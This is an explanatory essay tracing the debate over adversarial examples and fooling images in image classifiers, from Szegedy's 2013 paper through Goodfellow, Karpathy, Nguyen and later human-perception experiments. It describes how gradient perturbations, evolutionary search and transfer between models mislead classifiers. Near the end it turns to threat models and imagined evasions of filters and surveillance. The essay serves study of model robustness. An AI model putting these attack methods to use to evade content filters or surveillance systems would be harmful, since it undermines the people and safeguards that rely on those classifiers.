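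The lightly penalised linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the two small networks with hidden layers, since the nearest adversarial example was about as close. The hidden layers cut the error on normal digits from 7.4% to about 1.6%.

Few readers noticed these rows, and the paper itself gave them little reason to. Its abstract is about deep networks, and the explanation it explores depends on having many layers. For each layer φₖ, Szegedy and colleagues calculated a number Lₖ that limits how far the layer can drive two inputs apart:

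‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

A change r to the image can then move the final output by at most ‖r‖ times the product of all the Lₖ. For the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights, the limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. On this account, a tiny change can grow at every layer until it changes the network's classification. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough limits would guarantee that none do.

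Shalizi found the explanation unpersuasive, partly because such a limit describes the whole function and gives little information about how it behaves near a particular image. The linear classifiers are a stronger objection because they also fail, and with only one layer, nothing can build up from layer to layer.

Shalizi's slides of November 2014 did not mention the linear classifiers, but "to be fair", he asked what adversarial examples would look like for any other classifier. He wanted someone to try a support vector machine, and a month later he thought it entirely possible that every method working with many features was open to similar attacks. Battista Biggio's group had already done so in 2013, using gradients to alter a handwritten digit until a support vector machine misclassified it, but there had been little contact between that line of research and the work on neural networks.

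### Lipton's argument from simpler models

On 26 January 2015, KDnuggets published *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, a reply to the critics by Zachary Lipton (2015), a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. By then the press had also covered fooling images, which look like nonsense to people but are assigned to a familiar class by a network with high confidence. Lipton thought the 2013 paper was careful and modest, and the coverage sensational.

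He wrote that the results are shocking only to someone who imagines that a feed-forward network has something like human cognition. He argued that a reader who sees the network as a function with many inputs and many adjustable weights should ask whether other such functions have the same problem.

Lipton answered with the examples of logistic regression and decision trees. Logistic regression, an old statistical method, adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. If it uses thousands of features, someone can reverse its answer by making a single numerical feature very high or very low, and a person who can look at only a few features at a time might not notice. If the feature has a very large weight, even a small change is enough. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can be just as fragile, because changing the answer to one yes-or-no question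 may send a case to the wrong final branch.

From these cases he concluded that for nearly any model with many features and degrees of freedom, it is easy to construct inputs that make it fail. Deep networks are such models, so their failure should not be surprising. He explained fooling images similarly. A linear classifier is most confident far from the boundary between its classes, so it can be confident about a point that is also far from all the data. He also doubted that most attackers would have the access to a model needed to search for such inputs.

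Lipton's examples do not fully support his conclusion. Pushing one feature to an extreme is a large change to that feature, and a pixel cannot go beyond black or white, as Lipton acknowledged. Turning a yes into a no is the largest change that a binary feature allows. The 2013 pictures were remarkable because no pixel had to change much. Lipton showed that simple models can be fooled, but he did not explain why small changes across a whole picture should be enough to fool a model.

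### Karpathy's ten numbers

The missing step was already in the paper that introduced the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues complained there that readers often took adversarial examples for a flaw of deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers had the same problem. Their explanation begins with a linear score, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, written w·x. Move every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the new score is:

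w·(x + η) = w·x + εmn

The gain εmn grows with the number of inputs, which is why a change as faint as the panda's can be enough.

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, illustrated this with a ten-number example in his blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (30 March 2015). His classifier computes the score s = w·x and converts it into the probability of class 1 with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive score means class 1 and a negative score means class 0. Every weight is either 1 or −1. To raise the score, he added 0.5 to each input with a positive weight and subtracted 0.5 from each input with a negative one.

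| Input | Weight | Product | Altered input | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | | **−3** | | **2** |

Before the change, the score is −3 and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. Each of the ten shifts adds 0.5 to the score, so the total rises by 5, from −3 to 2. The probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

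A shift of 0.5 is not small compared with inputs whose average size is 2.3, but the shift can be smaller when there are more inputs. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If the weights were still 1 or −1, shifting each number by about 0.0004 would add the same 5 points.

A large number of inputs makes a classifier vulnerable to tiny shifts only when the products of its ordinary inputs and weights mostly cancel, a condition missing from the formula. In the table, the original positive products add up to 10 and the negative ones to −13, which leaves a score close to zero, while the ten shifts all move the score in the same direction. If ordinary inputs agreed with the weights as consistently as the shifts do, the original score would also grow with the number of inputs, and a tiny shift could not reverse it.

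Karpathy then tried the method on photographs. He shrank the 1.2 million ImageNet training images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier on them, with 12.3 million weights, one for each number in the picture and each of the 1,000 classes. The weights for a class form a blurry template. The template for Granny Smith apples is positive for green and negative for red and blue, so the classifier roughly measures how much green there is in the middle of the picture. In a linear classifier, these weights are also the gradient of the class's score with respect to the picture, so Karpathy could raise the goldfish score just by adding a faint copy of the goldfish template. This changed the classifier's label for one photograph from kit fox to goldfish, with high confidence. Adding the school bus template worked as well.

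Karpathy also varied the penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the classifier's templates were smooth and pictures had to change visibly before it gave a confident wrong answer, but its accuracy was only 1.6%. With a very weak penalty, the templates were noisy and accuracy was 2.8%, but almost invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. The three linear digit classifiers of 2013 show the same trade-off between accuracy and resistance. Karpathy did not know whether the trade-off held for deeper models.

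Karpathy concluded that the effect was not a flaw of deep learning itself, but was inherited from its linear operations. His experiment does not sufficiently support this conclusion because, as he pointed out himself, a network can consist largely of linear operations and still be a very non-linear function as a whole.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tested whether deep networks resemble linear ones. They made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers. When the deep network and a linear softmax classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. The deep network's mistakes were thus much like those of a linear classifier,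 though Goodfellow and colleagues granted that their hypothesis did not explain all of them.

### Goodfellow's eight myths

Lipton discussed his post at length with Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio in its comments. The editor of KDnuggets asked Goodfellow to expand his comments, and the site published the result on 15 July 2015 as a list of eight misconceptions.

| Belief | Goodfellow's answer |
|---|---|
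| Adversarial examples do not matter, because they do not occur in practice | They occur when there is a real adversary, and training on them can improve accuracy on normal data |
| Deep learning is more vulnerable than other machine learning | Every model tested so far has them, including simple traditional ones |
| The extreme non-linearity of deep models causes them | Deep models behave too linearly |
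| They are hard to find and lie in small pockets | Models misclassify most arbitrary points in the space of images |
| The best defence is to spot them and refuse to classify them | An adversary also gains from a refusal, and people can classify them correctly |
| An attacker needs access to the model | Examples made for one model also fool others |
| Standard regularisation would solve the problem | Several traditional methods failed |
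| Nobody knows whether the brain makes similar mistakes | The same examples do not fool people |

The simplest model that Goodfellow named was nearest neighbour, which stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the most similar one. The linear explanation can apply to it even though it has no weights. Whether the new image is closer to one stored image or another, by ordinary geometric distance, depends on a weighted sum of its pixels, and the weights are the differences between the two stored images. Many small changes to the pixels can therefore add up, as they do in a linear model.

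Experiments supported his claim about regularisation, which covers methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, a remedy similar to one proposed by a Slashdot reader. The networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, against 89.4% without it. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, misclassified 97.5%. A penalty on large weights was either too weak to help or so strong that the network could not learn even its training digits properly.

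Goodfellow's answer about small pockets is less convincing. He cited a network that classified roughly 70% of random-noise images as horses with high confidence. Such noise is a fooling image and has no correct class. The result shows that the network is overconfident far from its training data, but it is weak evidence of how much of the space around a real photograph is misclassified. A figure in the same article is better evidence. It plots the class scores for a picture of a car as the perturbation is scaled from −10 to 10 times its original size. The scores rise and fall in nearly straight lines, so an error in that direction covers a long stretch rather than an isolated point.

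### High accuracy with little resistance

Karpathy's linear classifier was about thirty times better than chance, but it was right only 3% of the time, so its failures are not surprising. It mislabeled his kit fox before he altered the picture, so the fox was not an adversarial example by the 2013 definition. His experiment isolates the mechanism well. However, the surprise in 2013 was that networks could be so good on normal photographs and so bad on nearly identical ones, and a linear classifier of photographs cannot reproduce that combination.

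The linear digit classifiers are better evidence. One of them classified 92.6% of normal test digits correctly but failed after a change about as small as the ones that fooled the networks. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still fragile without being deep. But digits are easy to classify, and the changes were much larger than those made to the photographs.

The linear explanation accounts for how a small change can have a large effect, but not for why a model that could avoid the problem fails to do so. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that a network with a large enough hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that stays flat around each training image and still differs between images, which a linear classifier cannot. For this reason they found the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", and Karpathy saw depth as the best hope of a solution. But the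 argument can also be used against deep networks, because if they can represent such a function and are still fragile, something in their training must be making them so.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the vulnerability on the effort to make networks easy to train. Developers choose nearly linear components because gradients pass through them easily, and ordinary training does not reward resistance to perturbations. The non-robust features that Engstrom and colleagues described are a further cause, found in the data. Any method that rewards accuracy will tend to learn these features, whatever its design.

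### Hype on both sides

Much of the dispute was about the reputation of deep learning. Google and Facebook were investing heavily, and the press had promised machines that think. Rosebrock and Vice both welcomed the altered images as a correction and ended with a warning against hype, though Rosebrock also made clear that he supported the research. Lipton said the hype "cuts both ways" because success had made deep learning a target, and problems common to machine learning now made headlines as if they were unique to deep learning.

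The defenders also had a stake in deep learning. Goodfellow worked at Google, and Karpathy specialized in deep networks. Lipton said in *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) that he was wary of the hype, but he had just joined the field with a 30-page review of recurrent networks. Their central claim could be checked, however, and results from linear digit classifiers confirmed it.

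Pointing out that other classifiers share the weakness was still a strange defence of deep learning. It showed that deep learning was no worse than its rivals, which matters to someone choosing between methods, but it also gave more reason to worry about Mike James's question of whether anyone should trust these systems with lives. It also undercut biodata's plan to combine methods with different blind spots, at least for methods whose mistakes coincide as often as those of the softmax classifier and the maxout network.

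### Which models are vulnerable

Even if all learned classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, they are not equally vulnerable. At ε = 0.25, a large and visible change, the linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of adversarial digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The RBF network got 55.4% wrong, and its confidence dropped sharply when it was mistaken, which would have warned a user. But RBF units cope badly with ordinary variation in how an object looks, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks from them, the networks could not fit their own training data. Their most resistant model was a deep maxout network trained on adversarial examples, which got 17.9% of them wrong under the same one-step attack, compared with 89.4% without that training.

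In 2015 it was still unclear whether decision trees could be fooled in the same way. They have no gradient to follow, but Karpathy expected that an attacker could find harmful changes by trial and error, and said he had not seen anyone confirm it. Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph confirmed it in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), which showed that both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits.

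Deep networks with ordinary training remain vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability caused by features of the data from vulnerability caused by blind spots in one set of weights. Neither cause is unique to deep learning, since other classifiers also learn from data and many also have weights.

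## Do networks see as people do?

Linear classifiers, decision trees and deep networks all give wrong answers on slightly altered inputs, but people apparently do not. Nobody reported seeing an ostrich in the altered school bus picture of 2013. According to the perception reading, networks must recognise things by different means than people do, because the network's answer depends on a change to the picture that people cannot see.

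If both premises are true, the network responds to something in the picture that has no effect on people. But this difference may come from what each receives rather than how each recognizes objects, since eyes and screens limit what reaches the brain, while a network gets the exact pixel values. Two people may recognize a dog by the same features even if only one has sharp enough eyes to see a faint pattern on its coat. The argument also doesn't show that networks and people have little in common, since they agree about most ordinary photographs. Nor does it show that people have no blind spots of their own, because nobody could run the 2013 search on a brain.

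Goodfellow and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion that avoids these difficulties. Computer vision researchers often measured how different two pictures look by the distance between a network's internal responses to them. If two pictures that nobody can tell apart get responses as different as those for a panda and a gibbon, that measure must be flawed, whatever the reason people miss the change.

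### Pictures that mean nothing to people

In December 2014, a year after the Szegedy preprint, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) took the opposite approach in the preprint of *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for pictures that a network would classify with near certainty, and most of what they found meant nothing to people. They called these pictures fooling images.

They worked with a freely available copy of AlexNet and with LeNet, a smaller network for MNIST digits. They found the images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. For every class, the algorithm kept the image that had received the network's highest confidence so far. At each step it picked one of these images and changed it at random. If the network gave the new image a higher confidence for any class than it had given the image kept for that class, the new image replaced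 the old one.

Some of the images began as random noise, which the algorithm changed pixel by pixel, and they look like television static. For others, a small program computed the colour of each pixel from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used this second method to breed recognisable pictures by selecting the ones they liked, so Nguyen and colleagues hoped their algorithm would produce recognisable pictures too. Most of its pictures were unrecognisable, but the networks still classified them with high confidence.

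| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static was much less effective against AlexNet, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search still found images that AlexNet accepted with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the score for a chosen class. This gave mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

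The patterned images are the most informative because they show some of the cues the network used. The "starfish" is orange and sea-blue, the "baseball" has lines like red stitches across a white area, and the "remote control" has buttons in a grid. Many of the images repeat the same element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence usually fell a little. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object, since a network that had learned the structure of a remote control should be less confident when an image has too many rows of buttons.

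Many fooling images worked on more than one network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the patterned images, though both were at least 99% confident about only 6% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that these networks learn only p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Such a model divides the space of possible images among its classes, including vast regions that contain no photographs. A picture can therefore lie deep inside the "school bus" region and look nothing like a bus. A generative model also learns p(x), how likely the image is to occur, so a tiny p(x) could mark its answer as unreliable. Nobody could yet build a good generative model for pictures as complex as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and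 colleagues left the idea untested. A generative model of digits had not stopped Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbations, but the perturbed images still looked much like digits, unlike static.

Retraining worked better with photographs than with digits. The researchers added a class for fooling images, trained a new network and ran the search again. With digits, they repeated this until they had trained fifteen networks. By then fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. With photographs, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, so it had learned to spot the style of the program that made the images, which would not necessarily help against images made in another way.

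Fooling images and imperceptible perturbations are different failures. An altered photograph of a bus still has a correct label, and the alteration moves it just across a nearby boundary between classes, whereas a fooling image fits none of the network's classes and can lie far from any boundary. Fooling images are useful evidence that networks see differently from people because the limits of human eyesight cannot explain them, since anyone can see black and yellow stripes. They are weaker evidence in that AlexNet had to choose one of its 1,000 classes and could not answer "none of these".

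Its confidence is less impressive for the same reason. A network like AlexNet turns the scores s₁, s₂, … of its classes into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they measure how far one class is ahead of the others. If the network's raw score for "school bus" is 15 higher than its score for each of the other 999 classes, the probability of "school bus" is 99.97%, even if the picture looks nothing like a bus.

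### The press in the winter of 2014–15

Fooling images were funny and easy to print, and they drew a great deal of attention. Altmetric, a company that counts online mentions of research, ranked the paper second among 11,133 preprints from the same three months. On 17 December 2014, a user called anguyen8 posted about the work on Slashdot under the title *Research Highlights How AI Sees and How It Knows What It's Looking At* (anguyen8, 2014). The user asked whether networks see the way people do and answered "Nope". The same user name appears in Anh Nguyen's university e-mail address, so the post probably came from Nguyen, the paper's first author.

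Wired went further, calling it a fact that computer vision and human vision "are nothing alike" in an article that Slate reprinted on 6 January 2015 as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures*. Yet the article also said that a school bus can look like yellow and black bands if you squint, and that the picture AlexNet classified as a ski mask does resemble an exaggerated face. Jeff Clune, who led the research group, suggested that a network picks up several cues for each object, some familiar to people and others as fine as a particular string of coloured pixels, and that any one of them can be enough to identify it. He also said that face recognition has the same weakness.

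Clune had discussed the findings that December at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) in Montreal, and told Wired that the reactions there fell roughly into two groups. More experienced researchers, who were generally older, might have predicted a different outcome but found the result understandable. Newer ones were struck that such powerful programs could be so plainly wrong. Clune attributed this to a generational shift. A few years earlier, people who worked with neural networks had built them themselves, but many now used ready-made ones in what he called a "gold rush". This is one author's impression of conversations about his own paper, but it fits Lipton's view that the results shock only people who expect a network to think like a person.

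MIT Technology Review's article, *"Smart" Software Can Be Tricked into Seeing What Isn't There* (2014), quoted Ryan Adams of Harvard University, who was not surprised. Adams thought the static made sense because the object usually fills only a small part of a training photograph and the rest does not matter. He also saw a similarity to people, who have found familiar objects in random patterns such as the stars for thousands of years. The article wrongly described one copy of AlexNet drawing guitars while another graded them. The evolutionary algorithm made the pictures.

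Slashdot readers left 130 comments, which included most of the objections that psychologists later tested. One reader thought the results made networks seem more like people, who see faces in static and Bigfoot in shadows. He or she also thought the "peacock" did look a bit like a peacock. Another asked, "did you see a peacock before you read the label?" Others complained that the network had no way to reject a picture. Nguyen and colleagues had already tested this by retraining networks with an added class for rejects, which helped a good deal with photographs but not at all with digits.

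Some reports and readers treated the two kinds of failure as one. I Programmer, which had covered the altered photographs in May, followed up with an article on the fooling images, and a Slashdot reader described both as one alleged "deep flaw" that would vanish if the network saw a moving picture. In 2016, Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* described altered images as a kind of hallucination. It explained the attacks by saying that networks expect to find something meaningful in almost every input. That may explain why a network classifies noise as a horse, but not why it fails to recognize a panda in an altered picture of one. Lipton, in KDnuggets, took care to discuss the two papers separately. Goodfellow called fooling images "rubbish class examples".

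### Contours, false fronts and a clever horse

Together, the two failures are stronger evidence than either alone that networks don't see as people do. Cosma Shalizi added Nguyen and colleagues' paper to his notes in December 2014, and in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* he compared how people and networks divide up the space of images. Each contour in this space encloses all the images that get the same label. Szegedy and colleagues had found that changes too small for people to see can move an image across the network's contours. Nguyen and colleagues had found images that look enormously different to people but lie within the same contour for the network. Shalizi concluded that the two sets of contours are "nothing at all like" each other, even though the networks do well on new photographs.

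High test scores did not settle whether networks see as people do, because photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of images. A network's contours can match a person's there and diverge everywhere else. But "nothing at all like" is too strong, because the small region where they match contains almost every picture anyone takes.

Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point more harshly by comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village. Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up sham villages to impress Catherine the Great as she travelled past. In their analogy, a classifier's good results on ordinary pictures hide its failure to learn the concepts that determine the right label.

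Other researchers preferred the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the people around him, whose expressions and posture changed when he reached the right number. Bob Sturm, who studies software that analyses music, applied the story to machine learning. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) defines a "horse" as a system that appears to solve a problem when it does not. In a blog post for Queen Mary University of London, *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, he used the story to explain why such programs seem to work until someone tests them properly. CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks on classifiers, takes its name from one of his talks. Goodfellow said in his 2018 lecture that adversarial examples likewise show that algorithms often get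 "the right answer for the wrong reason".

Both comparisons go too far if they suggest that the network has learned nothing real. Hans knew no arithmetic, and his cue failed when the questioner did not know the answer. A network's cues keep working on photographs that nobody in the laboratory has seen, and the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues indicate that many of these cues are real regularities that people do not use. The cues are "wrong" in the sense that someone can fake them without changing the object. Buckner asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them, which makes it less obvious that human features are the correct ones.

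### Would they be illusions for people?

The view that these perturbations show networks see differently from people assumes that people are immune to them. Ran Bi, in KDnuggets, and Mike James, in I Programmer, wondered in 2014 whether the human brain has similar blind spots. Optical illusions show that human vision makes systematic mistakes, so the idea was not far-fetched.

Goodfellow argued in 2015, when discussing the last of his eight myths, that the brain does not make the same kind of mistake as networks. He admitted that nobody has access to the brain's "weights", but argued that nobody needs them, because adversarial examples transfer between models that learn the same task. If the brain made the same kind of mistake, examples made for a network would also fool people, and the altered photographs would be optical illusions. But people see nothing odd in them.

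This is a clever use of transfer, but it leaves part of Bi's question open. It shows at most that people do not share the networks' blind spots, and people may have others that only a search on the brain would reveal. The argument also depends on transfer being more reliable than it was. The smallest perturbations made for one digit network had fooled a network trained on other digits less than a tenth of the time, and anyone who only glanced at a few pictures would miss an equally weak effect on people. The famous panda could not have been an illusion for readers anyway, because the two printed pictures were identical. Finding out whether people are immune required experiments that could detect small effects.

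### A glimpse of an altered picture

Goodfellow co-authored the first thorough experiment, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). The researchers designed it to give the perturbations the best chance of transferring to people. They made each perturbation fool ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool another network. They added a layer in front of the networks to blur the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They also showed the pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even on unaltered ones. This made a small effect easier to measure and left the brain little time for the feedback that those networks lack.

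The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut off further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had a perturbation meant to make networks choose the wrong class. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. These flipped perturbations spoiled the picture about as much but hardly affected the networks.

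Participants made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the unaltered ones or the controls. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 did worse than on the controls. The difference from the controls was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

In a further test, participants saw a picture that belonged to neither of the two classes they could choose from. For example, they had to choose between cat and dog when shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than they would have by chance. So the perturbation didn't just make pictures harder to see, but carried some information about its target that people could pick up.

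But these perturbations were larger than those of 2013, and people could see them on the screen. They changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, or 40 in the aeroplane test, compared with an average of less than two steps in the ostrich photographs. Viewers with unlimited time still generally named the right animal. To explain this, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust when they have time to look, or that people may remain highly vulnerable to perturbations that a search on feedforward networks cannot find. Goodfellow's argument about illusions left the second possibility open.

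### Guessing the machine's answer

A year later, Zhou and Firestone (2019), two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, examined images that researchers had made without considering how people would see them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments online, with 200 people in most of them. Half of the experiments used Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images, and one used the static.

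In the simplest experiment, people saw a patterned image with the machine's label and one random label, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly everyone did better than chance. In a version that didn't mention a machine, people answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify.

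Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone had measured agreement between people and the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed.

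| What people saw and chose from | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned image: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned image: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images: find the one that matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
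| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Object with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network about five times as often as they would have by chance, but they still disagreed with it on nine pictures in ten. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, such as one that the network labeled "chain-link fence" and that does look like one.

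Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. For ten patterned images, they asked participants to choose between the network's label and three others that shared some obvious feature with the picture. The alternatives for an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had classified the curve as a volcano with over 99% confidence, from 1,000 classes that included the lighter and the lamp. People could apparently use colour and shape to rule out absurd labels, but not to find the network's label among plausible ones. When the researchers made new static images with a standard method, agreement was at chance.

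They also picked 20 images that at least nine of ten networks put in the same class. If transfer between networks reflected something that people share, people should have agreed with the machines more often on these images. When the alternative labels were plausible, people agreed with the machines slightly less often than chance. This supports Goodfellow's side of the illusion argument, at least for fooling images.

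None of these experiments tested the panda. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from. But they thought this reveals little about how people recognise objects, because the limits of the eye or the screen could explain it. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot fully explain the difference between people and networks, since networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or pose, and everybody can see those changes.

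Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that looking like something is different from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. People can express this difference, but a classifier that must always pick a label cannot. On this view, some of the apparent gap between people and networks comes from asking them different questions.

### Small changes and unlimited time

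In 2023, a team that again included Goodfellow ran a large human test of the small perturbations that had started the debate. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began with an experiment like the one of 2018, with the same numbers of participants, and found that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on adversarial pictures than on the upside-down controls. They acknowledged that the large perturbations in this experiment might work partly by covering up important details. When 50 other people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures, against 8.9% of controls.

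Their main experiments let people look for as long as they liked at perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Each participant saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. The photograph showed neither, so participants could not use its original content to choose, and someone unaffected by the perturbations would be right half the time.

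People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks would choose. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for all four pairs of classes. Even at two steps, about the size of the changes in the ostrich photographs, the 389 participants in this experiment picked the expected version 52% of the time. This effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and two related experiments with similar numbers of people also found it. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose the expected version 85.3% of the time.

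This result contradicts the strict form of the perception reading's first premise, because a change that affects people's choices is not completely invisible to them. But the photographs are not illusions, since participants rarely misnamed a single altered picture, even at 16 steps, and the effect appeared only when they had no better basis for choosing. Goodfellow was right in 2015 that people are not fooled the way networks are, but wrong to treat the lack of an obvious illusion as proof that the perturbations do not affect people at all. People seem to respond faintly to some of the same patterns but give them far less weight than the object in the picture.

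How much networks differ from people also depends on the network. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, like AlexNet, with those from a newer self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. When people were asked which of two altered pictures looked more like the target, they more often chose the one from the self-attention network. That network relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. The contrast Shalizi drew in 2014 therefore partly reflected the networks of the time, although people and newer networks still make systematically different errors.

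None of these experiments used the brain itself to search for perturbations. In his notes, Shalizi had imagined evolving pictures to excite the face-responsive cells in a monkey's brain as much as possible. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that came close, in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate such cells and used it to alter pictures towards another category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted. However, the alterations were easy to see, so the experiment does not show whether changes as small as those that fool AlexNet can also fool the brain.

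## Does an attacker need access to the model?

It helps an attacker that people barely react to the altered pictures, because anyone who looks at one is unlikely to raise the alarm. But the attacker first has to find the right alteration, and the methods of 2013 and 2014 both needed the network's gradients, which outsiders can rarely compute. In 2015 and 2016, the case for treating the perturbations as a security threat depended largely on whether an outsider could find them without access to the gradients.

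### Weaknesses, exploits and threats

Security specialists distinguish between weaknesses, exploits and threats, which early reports tended to mix up. A weakness is a property of a system that someone could use to make it misbehave, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. A threat is a possible attack by someone with a reason and the means to carry it out. If a bent paper clip can open a lock, the lock has a weakness and opening it with the clip is an exploit, but there is little threat if the lock is on an empty shed.

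A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It matters because a defense that stops one attacker may not stop another who knows more about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot inspect the model and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs.

By these definitions, Szegedy and colleagues had found a weakness and a white-box way to exploit it on their own computers, but had not described a threat.

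Others soon imagined attacks. In May 2014, Mike James's article in I Programmer and the Slashdot post of the same day had warned about safety-critical systems and self-driving cars, but a car can mistake a pedestrian for clear road without an attacker. The Wired article on fooling images, which Slate reprinted in January 2015, came closer to describing a security threat. It suggested that people might slip pornography past safe-search filters, pass for someone else with a 3-D printed nose, or hide from a surveillance system behind a precisely shaped mask.

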